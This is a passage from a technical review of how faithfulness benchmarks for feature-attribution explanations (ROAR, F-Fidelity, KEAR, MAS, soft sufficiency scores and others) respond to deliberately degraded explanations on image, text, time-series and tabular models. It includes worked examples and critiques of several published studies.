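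Under LeRF, all four benchmarks had a correlation of 1.00 in every row of this table. For the GradCAM maps, this may have little to do with faithfulness, because noise also scatters the deletions. If scattered deletions reduce accuracy more than a compact patch does, noisier explanations will cause larger losses in both directions of removal, which improves their scores under MoRF and worsens them under LeRF. A measure that responded only to how scattered the deletions were could therefore have a correlation of +1 in both directions, and ROAR came very close to that on CIFAR-100.

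Zheng and colleagues describe a further problem with ROAR, information leakage, in which the pattern of deleted pixels can help the retrained network predict the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. If this bias gives blurred maps better scores, it should have helped the intact GradCAM map, so it can't explain the +0.99.

F-Fidelity did best on the GradCAM series for CIFAR-100, but its correlation of −0.60 means it still ranked some explanations in the wrong order. For example, it would get this score if it ranked the intact explanation fourth instead of first and swapped the two noisiest ones. A random ordering of six explanations does at least this well 12% of the time. The standard deviation over runs was 0.00, so the error appears to be systematic, and more runs would not remove it. With LayerCAM, F-Fidelity's correlation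 was only −0.26, which a random ordering matches or beats about a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues call this result superior, but it is superior only to those of the other three benchmarks.

One possible reason is that F-Fidelity limits how many pixels the evaluator deletes but not how close together they are. With a smooth GradCAM map at s = 20%, the evaluator deletes half the pixels in a fifth of the image. The copy was fine-tuned on images with the same number of deletions in random places, so it may still be unreliable when the deletions are concentrated in one area.

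Combining the removal levels also hides some failures. Plain Fidelity has an excellent combined correlation of −0.97 for GradCAM on Tiny ImageNet, but its correlations at single removal levels average only −0.42. For SmoothGrad Squared on CIFAR-100, its combined correlation is −0.68 and its single-level average is −0.36. F-Fidelity averages −1.00 at single levels in all three series where its combined correlation is −1.00.

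R-Fidelity averaged −0.99 or better in those three series without any fine-tuning, so most of the improvement over plain Fidelity there seems to come from deleting fewer features at random. Fine-tuning can also help on its own. When Zheng and colleagues added it to plain Fidelity for SmoothGrad Squared on CIFAR-100, the rankings improved markedly, though F-Fidelity still did better. The full F-Fidelity procedure made the most difference in the GradCAM series on CIFAR-100, where R-Fidelity had a weak tendency to rank noisier explanations higher and F-Fidelity had a moderate tendency to rank cleaner ones higher.

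### Time series and text

For time series, Zheng and colleagues tested an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, and used Integrated Gradients as the reference. On one dataset, PAM, which contains recordings of eight human activities from 17 sensors, all four benchmarks had perfect combined correlations in both directions. But the noise proportion in this test stopped at 0.5, so the result doesn't show how the benchmarks would score a completely worthless explanation.

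The other dataset, Boiler, contains sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults. Its noise series ran from 0 to 1, and the results were the opposite of those on images, with MoRF working well and LeRF poorly:

| Boiler, all removal levels combined | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF (ideal −1) | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| LeRF (ideal +1) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

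Plain Fidelity is nearly useless on Boiler with LeRF, although the image results alone might suggest that LeRF is the safer direction. This weakness may be specific to this experiment, since other results in the paper's appendix show LeRF correlations of 0.91, 0.86, 1.00 and 1.00 for the same dataset.

On Boiler, tied scores left some correlations undefined for Fidelity and ROAR at single removal levels. The dataset's size probably contributed, because with 400 recordings accuracy can change only in steps of 0.0025, and several explanations can easily get the same score. R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity average over 50 random deletions for each recording, which makes the steps 50 times smaller. Their LeRF correlations at single levels averaged 0.69 for R-Fidelity and 0.79 for F-Fidelity. Some of their advantage on Boiler may therefore come from finer measurement rather than from more familiar inputs.

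For text, the researchers compared only Fidelity, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity. They tested an LSTM and a transformer on both sentences from film reviews (SST2) and yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ). Nearly all the combined MoRF correlations were −1.00. The weakest clear result was −0.94, for plain Fidelity with the transformer on SST2.

The paper also prints +1.00 for plain Fidelity with the transformer on BoolQ, which would mean that the metric ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. This is probably a misprint, since an earlier version of the paper prints −1.00. The +1.00 also conflicts with the neighbouring entries, which give +1.00 for the correlation between LeRF scores and noise, and −1.00 for the correlation between MoRF and LeRF scores. If both sets of scores had risen perfectly with noise, their correlation with each other would be +1.00.

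Plain Fidelity may do well on text because missing words affect text models less than missing pixels affect image models. When Zheng and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the input, the LSTM's accuracy on SST2 fell from 82.5% to 79.8%, while the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.2% to 41.8%. The fine-tuned ResNet stayed at 73.0%. They recommend measuring this drop before choosing a benchmark, and consider plain Fidelity enough if the drop is small. The check takes little compute but covers only scattered deletions, and a model that tolerates those can still respond erratically when a whole phrase or a compact region is missing.

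Fine-tuning also changes the model. In experiments on CIFAR-100, copies trained with a larger β kept more of their accuracy when pixels were missing but agreed less often with the original's predictions. F-Fidelity scores an explanation of the original model by the behaviour of the copy, so a large β could penalise a faithful explanation for highlighting features that only the original used. Zheng and colleagues consider β = 0.1 a reasonable compromise. On the examples they inspected, GradCAM produced similar heatmaps for the original and the copy, though this is weak evidence that the two models use the same features.

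### Tests that researchers run on their own measures

ROAR did badly in these experiments even though it had passed a smaller degradation test by its own inventors. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features according to the rule

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where z, η and ε are random and the label is positive if z is above 0. The vectors a and d stay the same for all examples. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features according to the correct ranking, a random one and the reverse of the correct one.

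With the reversed ranking, accuracy under ROAR didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone, when the evaluator began removing the four informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell much earlier. Hooker and colleagues interpret this early fall as an error of the older approach, because it makes a completely wrong ranking look informative.

However, the early fall may be a correct result for this model. All 16 features contain the disturbance η, so the model can use the twelve uninformative features to subtract it from the other four. These twelve are suppressor variables, like the neighbouring pixels in the tetromino images of Clark and colleagues. Removing them damages the original model's predictions because the model was using them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the four informative features alone, so it stays accurate. The test's "correct" ranking is based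 on where the information about the label lies. ROAR passed because it measures something similar, and passing didn't require it to detect what a particular model used.

An early test of plain Fidelity was even easier to pass. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey that proposed Fidelity as a measure, compared existing attribution methods with random importance scores. Most methods scored better than random, which the survey takes as a sign that Fidelity is correct. DeepLIFT scored worse than random on two datasets, and the survey says this is because DeepLIFT ignores the graph's structure. That may be right, but the test can hardly fail if a good result supports Fidelity and a bad one counts only against the attribution method. The test also included no partly degraded explanations.

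The F-Fidelity experiment is much more demanding. It uses six levels of damage and several kinds of data, and the correct order is known, so a benchmark's ranking errors can be detected. The paper also includes the GradCAM and LayerCAM series, in which F-Fidelity fell short. Still, F-Fidelity's inventors chose the references, the noise and the removal levels, and several of them had also worked on R-Fidelity, the strongest competitor. An independent group might choose references or kinds of damage that suit F-Fidelity less well.

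Zheng and colleagues checked whether their settings were unusually favourable. On 400 images of coloured digits, F-Fidelity's combined correlations remained stable when they varied α, β and the number of random deletions. But this check used the same kind of damage, and the digits are much simpler than the photographs on which F-Fidelity had trouble.

The F-Fidelity paper also compares two real methods, GradCAM and a simple gradient map. On Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM had the better average for both MoRF (0.229 against 0.202, where higher is better) and LeRF (0.055 against 0.105, where lower is better). The paper describes this result as expected because GradCAM's maps are more focused. But focused maps aren't necessarily faithful, and nobody knows the correct order of these two methods, so the comparison illustrates how to use F-Fidelity but can't validate it.

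The main experiment degraded explanations only with random noise, so its results don't separate the effect of inaccuracy from that of speckle. Shifting a GradCAM map sideways by increasing amounts would separate them, because the map stays smooth. If ROAR's correlation under MoRF changed from +0.99 to nearly −1 on these shifted maps, its failure on CIFAR-100 would be mainly a response to speckle. If the correlation stayed positive, ROAR would have a more general problem with explanations like GradCAM's.

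## Why a removal score can miss damage, and what repairs it

A removal score can stay flat or improve as an explanation gets worse. The cause may be the strange inputs that deletion creates, the values that replace what was deleted, the amount removed, or the retraining. The score may also ignore the sizes of the attributions. Fixing one of these faults usually leaves the others in place, so a tester has to find out which one is responsible.

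### Inputs unlike the training data

Noise in a heatmap scatters the deleted pixels, which can disturb a model more than deleting a compact patch. Suppose that blacking out a dog as one patch lowers the model's confidence by 0.3, while scattering the same number of black pixels over the photograph lowers it by 0.4, purely because the speckled picture is out of distribution. Under MoRF, pure noise then scores better than a correct heatmap.

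A tester can check for this by applying each deletion mask to a different photograph, where it has little to do with the evidence. If the scattered mask again causes a drop of 0.4 and the compact one causes a drop of only 0.05, the speckle explains the whole effect of the noise but little of the effect of the correct heatmap. The comparison is rough because subjects tend to be in the middle of photographs, so a borrowed compact mask will often cover some evidence.

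Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, encountered this problem with a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The network is a transformer, which cuts images into patches and combines them through a mechanism called attention. They deleted patches in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence over the deletion steps, so a low value is good. The table compares three attribution methods with a random order.

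| What replaces a patch | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| The scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. Gradually turning a Grad-CAM map into noise would have raised the score only from 0.347 to about 0.355. With attention masking, which makes the network compute its answer as if the patch did not exist, the same change would have raised the score from 0.336 to 0.512.

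The random order's score changed between the two procedures while Grad-CAM's hardly did, as one would expect if black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are. "Black" meant ten standard deviations below the mean, a value outside the range of every test scan. Filling patches with the scan's own lowest intensity already widened the gap to 0.153, so most of the improvement came from avoiding out-of-range values. Networks without attention can't use attention masking, but they can use this fill or F-Fidelity's fine-tuning.

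The study covers only 116 test scans and one network, which was right 57% of the time.

### The value that replaces a feature

The choice of replacement value can change which explanation scores best, even when the replacement looks ordinary. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. If removal sets a feature to 0, removing x₂ lowers the output by 5 and removing x₁ lowers it by 3, so the best MoRF order starts with x₂. If removal sets a feature to its average in the data, and the averages are 0 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 1, so the best order starts with x₁.

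Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They scored more than 15 attribution methods and tried 11 replacements, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement, both for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer.

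They also claim to prove that the problem exists for linear models. They say the best ranking multiplies each weight by the feature's value when removal sets features to 0, and uses the weights alone when removal adds random noise between 0 and 1. They are right about zeros, but the claim about noise is wrong as stated. Such noise averages ½ and raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weights gives the worst deletion score. The claim would be true for noise between −1 and 0. Their general conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the replacement either way.

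A change in the ranking is not always an error. For example, if Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, it is reasonable to score it by turning pixels black. But no single replacement suits every method, and anyone who chooses one can favour a particular method, on purpose or not.

Insertion ranked the methods on ResNet-50 much more stably, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and they found that about 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still out of distribution, as judged by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion may therefore favour methods that quickly bring the image closer to the training data, whatever the replacement. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy,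 but this did not make the ranking independent of the replacement either.

A tester can check a replacement by giving the model an image made only of that replacement. The model should assign all classes about equal probability, but for most of the replacements tested, it confidently predicted one class.

Filling the gaps with a generative model makes the images more natural but can restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct explanation highlights the snow, and the generative model will replace it with more snow. The score then barely changes, although the explanation is correct.

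To repair this, Picard and colleagues compute a replacement image for each model. They adjust the image until the activations entering the model's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the overall mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. These images removed information more effectively than the usual replacements and stayed closer to the training data. Damaged explanations may still not score worse than intact ones, so the new replacement needs its own degradation test.

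### Random words and a second way of removing them

Instead of looking for one ideal replacement, a tester can use several and compare each result with chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, do this for language models. They keep the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that an explanation ranks highest and compute how much of the prediction survives:

NSR = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty))

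Here s is the model's score for its original prediction, and "empty" means the prompt without the text. The explanation is then compared with 50 random sets of kept tokens of the same size, and the win rate is the share of these sets that it beats. A worthless explanation should have a win rate of about 50%.

The win rate is computed in two ways. Deletion removes the tokens outside the explanation, which leaves a fragment. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts, avoiding words that give away the label, so the text keeps its length. In one example, an explanation of why a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score falls from 0.78 to 0.72 with deletion and to 0.61 with infill. Measured from the empty prompt's score of 0.50, the explanation preserves 79% of the prediction with deletion and 39% with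 infill. Its win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models on four English tasks, using attention weights and gradients as explanations. For attention weights, switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 results across the 55% win rate they used as the threshold for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Its win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while Qwen 2.5's win rate on the same task was 77% with either method.

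Neither procedure is always stricter. On long film reviews, infill gave most models higher win rates than deletion, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long text leaves very little that reads like a review. On the shorter texts, the median difference was only 1.7 percentage points, so a few large differences account for much of the effect.

Comparison with the random sets also showed that some explanations did worse than chance. With deletion, this happened in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of them with gradients, which often favoured function words at the start of the sentence. This would not have been visible in a raw score, because keeping any tokens at all preserves part of the prediction. Three of the 18 are not clear failures, because their win rates were between 48.7% and 49.6%, and with 500 texts the standard error of a random explanation's win rate is about 1.3 points.

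The removal procedure can also cause a very low win rate. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens in GPT-2's input with a placeholder for unknown words, the win rate of the attention weights on short film reviews fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. They attribute the drop to the placeholder, because models of this kind produce degenerate output when it appears in the input. Deletion and infill can fail too, so disagreement between them doesn't show which one is right. They recommend treating the gap between the two as a measure of uncertainty.

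### The amount an explanation removes

Comparing explanations by removal makes sense only if each one removes the same amount. Deleting the top 10% of features ensures this, but some scores for language models use the attributions as probabilities. These soft scores, which *ReAGent* (2024) uses and credits to Zhao and Aletras, take attributions sᵢ between 0 and 1. In the variant for text generation,

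Soft-NS = max(0, D(empty) − D(kept)) / D(empty)

Soft-NC = D(removed) / D(empty)

where D is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities for the full text and for the altered one. For D(kept), each word survives with probability sᵢ, so a faithful explanation should keep D small. For D(removed), each word survives with probability 1 − sᵢ, and D should be large. For D(empty), no word survives. High values are good for both scores.

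An attribution with a higher average keeps more words, and a text with more words is usually closer to the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured the effect on film reviews with a Llama model:

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
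| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers came second. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation between the score and the number of words kept is 0.83.

This fault can reverse the result of a degradation test. If an attribution averages 0.1 and a tester mixes it with random numbers that average 0.5, the mixture at λ = 0.5 averages 0.3. It therefore keeps three times as many words as the original, and Soft-NS may rise even though the explanation is worse. If the tester instead uses the attribution's own shuffled values as noise, the average stays at 0.1 and the fault disappears. Running both series is therefore a simple way to detect it.

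Huang and Chan's correction fixes the expected share of words kept, π. It raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π, for i = 1, …, m

where m is the number of words. For example, the attributions (0.81, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01) average 0.29. With α = ½ they become (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which average 0.45 and have the same order. The corrected scores, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, use these new values. Huang and Chan compute them for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

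The correction worked well for π-Soft-NS. Random numbers had the lowest average score of the nine attributions across five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. It worked less well for π-Soft-NC, where random numbers still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other. On SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, random numbers had the best score for one model and the second-best for the other. Huang and Chan concede that real methods generally beat random numbers only when π is above 0.5. They don't know whether this is because the model needs context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

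Raising attributions to the power α also leaves any that are exactly 0 unchanged. If an explanation gives credit to only 30% of the words, no positive α can bring π above 0.3, so the software has to add a small constant before applying the power. Comparisons that use the uncorrected scores are hard to interpret unless they report how many words each method kept. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for language models, defines its evaluation with the uncorrected scores.

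### What a retrained network can learn from the gaps

The network that ROAR trains on incomplete images can learn from anything that still predicts the label, whether or not the original network used it.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always carry the same evidence, and the original model uses only x₁. The correct explanation gives x₁ all the credit. When the evaluator removes x₁ and retrains the model, the retrained model uses x₂ instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation scores no better than one that credits an irrelevant feature.

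The gaps can also reveal the label. Attribution methods usually explain the predicted class, so the pixels they highlight can depend on that class. A worthless method might highlight the top left corner whenever the network predicts "cat" and the bottom right corner whenever it predicts "dog". If the evaluator blacks out the highlighted corner, a new network can infer the class from the position of the black square.

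Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed this leak in 2022 and proposed ROAD (remove and debias) as a repair. ROAD makes the gaps hard to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It also skips the retraining. To measure the leak, a tester can train a small network on the masks alone, with 1 for deleted pixels and 0 for the rest. Accuracy above chance shows that the masks carry information about the label. This doesn't prove a fault, because a faithful mask of a handwritten 7 may well look like a 7.

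### The dispute over ROAR's verdict

Using ROAR, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to ROAR rather than to the attribution methods. They argue that ROAR unrealistically assumes nothing useful remains once the most important features are removed, because a trained network may not have used all the useful information.

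Their main objection is that ROAR removes features from the highest attribution to the lowest, so the most negative ones, which can be very informative, stay until the end. Suppose stripes appear in 60 of 100 zebra photographs and 40 of 100 tiger photographs. Since stripes point to "zebra" more than to "tiger", they get positive attributions in the zebra photographs and negative ones in the tiger photographs. ROAR therefore deletes them from the zebras and leaves them on the tigers. This raises the share of striped animals that are tigers from 40% to 100%, so the retrained network can use stripes to identify tigers.

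A feature can get a negative attribution even if it supports the predicted class. Suppose a feature raises the network's raw output for "cat" from 2 to 3 and its output for "dog" from 0 to 2. The softmax probability of "cat" then falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the feature's attribution for that probability is negative.

To fix this, Cai and colleagues keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest before retraining, a procedure they call KEAR. The table gives their accuracy results, in percent, when only 10% of the pixels remain. A good attribution gives low accuracy under ROAR, which keeps the lowest-ranked pixels, and high accuracy under KEAR.

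| Dataset and procedure | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, KEAR | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than removing pixels at random, although the difference for Integrated Gradients on STL-10 is within the variation between runs. Completely shuffling an attribution makes the removal random, so shuffling the Integrated Gradients maps for MNIST would have improved their ROAR result from 97.0 to about 78.6. With KEAR, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets.

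The CIFAR-10 results support the objection about signs. For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels was about as informative as the highest-ranked tenth, and both were more informative than a random tenth, as expected if pixels with large values of either sign matter most. Ranking pixels by absolute value before removing them is therefore a simpler repair. In the example Cai and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, it brought accuracy 6% below the accuracy after random removal.

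KEAR doesn't solve the redundancy problem. In the example with x₁ and x₂, an explanation that wrongly credits x₂ would score as well as the correct one, because a retrained model can use either. A variant, KAFT-C, handles this better because it retrains only the last layer and keeps the original network's hidden layers. If those layers ignore x₂, keeping x₂ doesn't help. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, KAFT-C is also about 100 times as fast as KEAR.

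The dispute remains unsettled for several reasons. Cai and colleagues have no known correct ranking of the methods. They expect Integrated Gradients to be best on theoretical grounds, partly because it uses a baseline. Their evaluation fills the gaps with the same baseline, which may favour the method. When Integrated Gradients scored no better than random under KAFT-C on a large transformer, they concluded that the method had failed there. They therefore count a result that contradicts the theory against the benchmark in one case and against the attribution method in the other.

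KEAR and KAFT-C may also be more vulnerable to leaks than ROAR. If KEAR keeps the corners highlighted by the worthless method that picks a corner for each class, the retrained network can reach perfect accuracy, and the method gets a perfect score. On MNIST, keeping a tenth of the pixels gave 99.0% accuracy, the same as the intact network, but some of that accuracy could come from the shape of the region that remains.

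The sign problem probably doesn't explain ROAR's worst result in the degradation tests either, a correlation of +0.99 for GradCAM on CIFAR-100. GradCAM normally sets negative values to zero, so ROAR would leave few negative attributions behind.

### Scores that ignore the sizes

Even a removal score without any of these faults cannot detect damage that leaves the order of the features unchanged. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, add a penalty for wrong sizes. As the evaluator inserts features in order of importance, they track two quantities at each step k:

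- MRₖ, the model's response, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
- DRₖ, the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the features inserted so far

The magnitude-aligned score (MAS) for insertion averages MRₖ − |MRₖ − DRₖ| and then rescales the result. The deletion version adds the penalty |MRₖ − DRₖ| instead of subtracting it, because a low deletion score is good.

In the six-feature model, the exact attribution (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) gives responses of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. The cumulative share of the attribution takes the same values, so the penalty is zero and the score before rescaling is 0.83. The absurd attribution (1000, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.67. Adding 1 to every value of the exact attribution, which gives credit to the two unused features, lowers the score to 0.74. Doubling every value of the exact attribution leaves the score at 0.83.

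Walker and colleagues tested MAS on 1,000 images from each of two datasets by adding either a constant or a little noise to the attributions. They measured how far the insertion or deletion curve moved relative to the original score. Adding the constant moved the ordinary curves by 0 and the MAS curves by 20 to 28 on their scale. With noise, the advantage of MAS was uneven. For a ResNet on ImageNet, ordinary insertion moved by 14.2 and MAS insertion by 14.7, but on satellite images they moved by 1.5 and 11.6. Walker and colleagues claim in their summary that MAS is four times as sensitive overall. But their measure counts movement in either direction, so a score that improved with noise would also look sensitive. They report that the individual curves show MAS lowering the score of modified attributions.

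MAS works as intended on the six-feature model because the model's output is the sum of its features' contributions. But for x₁ · x₂ with both inputs at 1, inserting the first feature leaves the output at 0, and inserting the second raises it to 1. MAS therefore penalizes the correctly calculated Shapley attribution (½, ½) by ½ at the first step.

MAS can also give concentrated maps high scores for the wrong reason. An image classifier often becomes confident after a few pixels, so MR rises quickly, and the penalty is small only if most of the attribution lies on those pixels. In an example from Walker and colleagues, ordinary insertion ranks a version of Integrated Gradients (0.992) above guided backpropagation (0.975), but MAS reverses the order (0.809 against 0.908). They consider this correct because the guided backpropagation map is sharper. Yet Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018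 that guided backpropagation maps hardly change when the network's upper layers are randomised, so sharpness is a poor reason to trust them.

### What to check when a score stays flat

The following order starts with checks that need little computation and leaves retraining until last.

1. Compare the removal orders. Count how many of the top 10% of features the intact and damaged explanations share. If they share nearly all of them, the damage was slight or changed only the sizes, and a removal score had little to detect. Use stronger damage, or a score that takes sizes into account.
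2. Score several random explanations. If the reference does no better, either it is poor or the removal procedure hides its quality. A model with a planted signal can help tell these apart.
3. Record how much each explanation removes or keeps. If the amounts differ, fix them and run the test again.
4. Show the model an input made only of replacement values, and apply the deletion masks to other inputs. A confident prediction or a large drop points to a problem with the removal procedure.
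5. Repeat the test with another replacement, preferably one within the normal range of the data. For a transformer, try attention masking.
6. If the benchmark retrains the model, rank the features by absolute value and see whether the result changes. Then train a network on the masks alone.

If the score is still flat, the damaged explanations may be no worse than the reference for this model. This can happen when the damage only shifts attribution within a planted watermark.

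## How scores for concentration, magnitude and stability respond

Removal scores use only the order of the features. Selbæk and Hammer used a degradation series to test five measures that depend on other properties, such as the size, concentration or stability of the attributions. They also added a measure of their own. Damaged explanations usually scored better than intact ones on sparseness and complexity, and also on infidelity when the damage was shuffling.

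The researchers used 13 real tabular datasets of 270 to 8,192 rows, on subjects such as wine quality, spam and concrete strength. They trained random forests, gradient boosting models, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 different train-test splits of each dataset. They explained every model with four methods. SHAP and LIME explain single predictions, while partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE) give one curve per feature.

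### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer turn this idea into a score as follows:

1. They write the explanation as one curve per feature. PDP and ALE already have this form. For SHAP, they sort the training examples into 20 groups by the feature's value, average the attributions in each group, and join the averages with straight lines. LIME gives slopes, so they first multiply each slope by the distance between the feature's value and its average.
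2. They shift each curve so that it averages 0 over the training data.
3. For each test example, they read off every curve at the example's value and add the readings to the average prediction.
4. They compare the rebuilt predictions g(x) with the model's predictions f(x):

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average f)²

Suppose a model's average predicted house price is 300,000. If the curves give +40,000 for this house's size and −15,000 for its age, the rebuilt prediction is 325,000. An R² of 1 means the rebuilt predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always giving the average.

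Intact SHAP explanations scored highest, with an average R² of 0.798, and PDP averaged 0.702. Shuffling the curves lowered these averages to −0.416 and −0.654, and ALE and LIME also fell below zero. Negative scores are expected here, because when a model only adds up the effects of independent features and the curves are exact, shuffling gives an R² of −1. Under the same conditions, adding noise with a standard deviation σ times that of each curve gives an R² of 1 − σ².

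An intact explanation can also score badly because curves for single features can't represent interactions. If a model computes x₁ · x₂ from independent features that each average 0, both PDP curves are correctly flat and R² is 0. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best approximation by one-feature effects. Consistent with this, PDP beat SHAP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP beat PDP by 0.096.

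The averaging in step 1 could produce a good score by itself, so as a control they also applied it to the model's own predictions, without any attributions. In a variant that fits a coefficient to each curve, the control averaged 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. They conclude that the explanations account for the differences between methods. But ALE's lead over the control is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the small margins suggest the fitted variant would be a poor test of an explanation. Their main measure fits no coefficients, so it can't correct a bad curve.

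### Six measures on the same series

For every dataset, model, split and explanation method, Selbæk and Hammer compared the intact explanation with four damaged versions. Three had added Gaussian noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 times each curve's standard deviation, and the fourth had shuffled curves. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the intact explanation scored better, with 0.5 expected by chance.

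| Damage | Faithfulness correlation | Rebuilt predictions (R²) | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Sparseness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.757 | 0.368 | 0.341 |
| Noise 1 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.887 | 0.361 | 0.333 |
| Noise 2 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.364 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.347 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Mean | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.738 | 0.346 | 0.324 |

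The new measure is not better than faithfulness correlation, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim it is. It was ahead on only 3 of the 13 datasets, and the average difference could be due to chance (p = 0.37).

### Why infidelity missed the shuffled curves

Selbæk and Hammer believe infidelity got this result because it mostly tests the sizes of the attributions, which shuffling doesn't change. That explains why infidelity might fail to tell the two versions apart, but its share should then be near 0.5, and 0.347 is well below that.

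The difference between slopes and contributions may explain more. A slope gives the change in output per unit of input, while a contribution gives the total effect of a feature's value compared with its average. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* and showed that, for very small changes to single features, the slope has the lowest infidelity. They advise against comparing slopes with contributions. In the six-feature model, every input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so slopes and contributions are equal. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, the explanations are contributions, and the random changes to the input have a standard deviation of only 0.2.

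For example, let f(x) = 3x, where x averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The slope is 3, and the contribution is 3x. If contributions go into the formula unconverted and without the scaling factor β, infidelity is the average of 0.2² · (3x − 3)², which is 0.72. Shuffling replaces x in the contribution with another value from the same distribution, so the average stays at 0.72. Noise of one standard deviation raises it to 1.08. Infidelity would detect noise but not shuffling. A blank explanation would score 0.36, better than the correct one.

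The straight lines between the points of a curve could then push the share below 0.5. Halfway between two shuffled values, the line averages them, so extreme values partly cancel. Over the whole curve, this reduces the variance by about a third and lowers infidelity to 0.60, so the shuffled explanation gets a better score than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer did not test this account. If it is right, infidelity may work properly once the contributions are converted to slopes. Faithfulness correlation avoids the problem because, in this experiment, it replaces features with their training averages. In the example, replacing a feature this way lowers the output by exactly that feature's contribution.

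### Why concentration scores favoured the damage

Sparseness and complexity gave the intact explanation the better score in only about a third of comparisons. According to Selbæk and Hammer, noise enlarges some attributions by chance, which makes the explanation more concentrated. For example, the attributions (3, 3, 3, 3) have a sparseness of 0, but adding noise of 1, −1, 2 and 0 changes them to (4, 2, 5, 3), which have a sparseness of 0.18.

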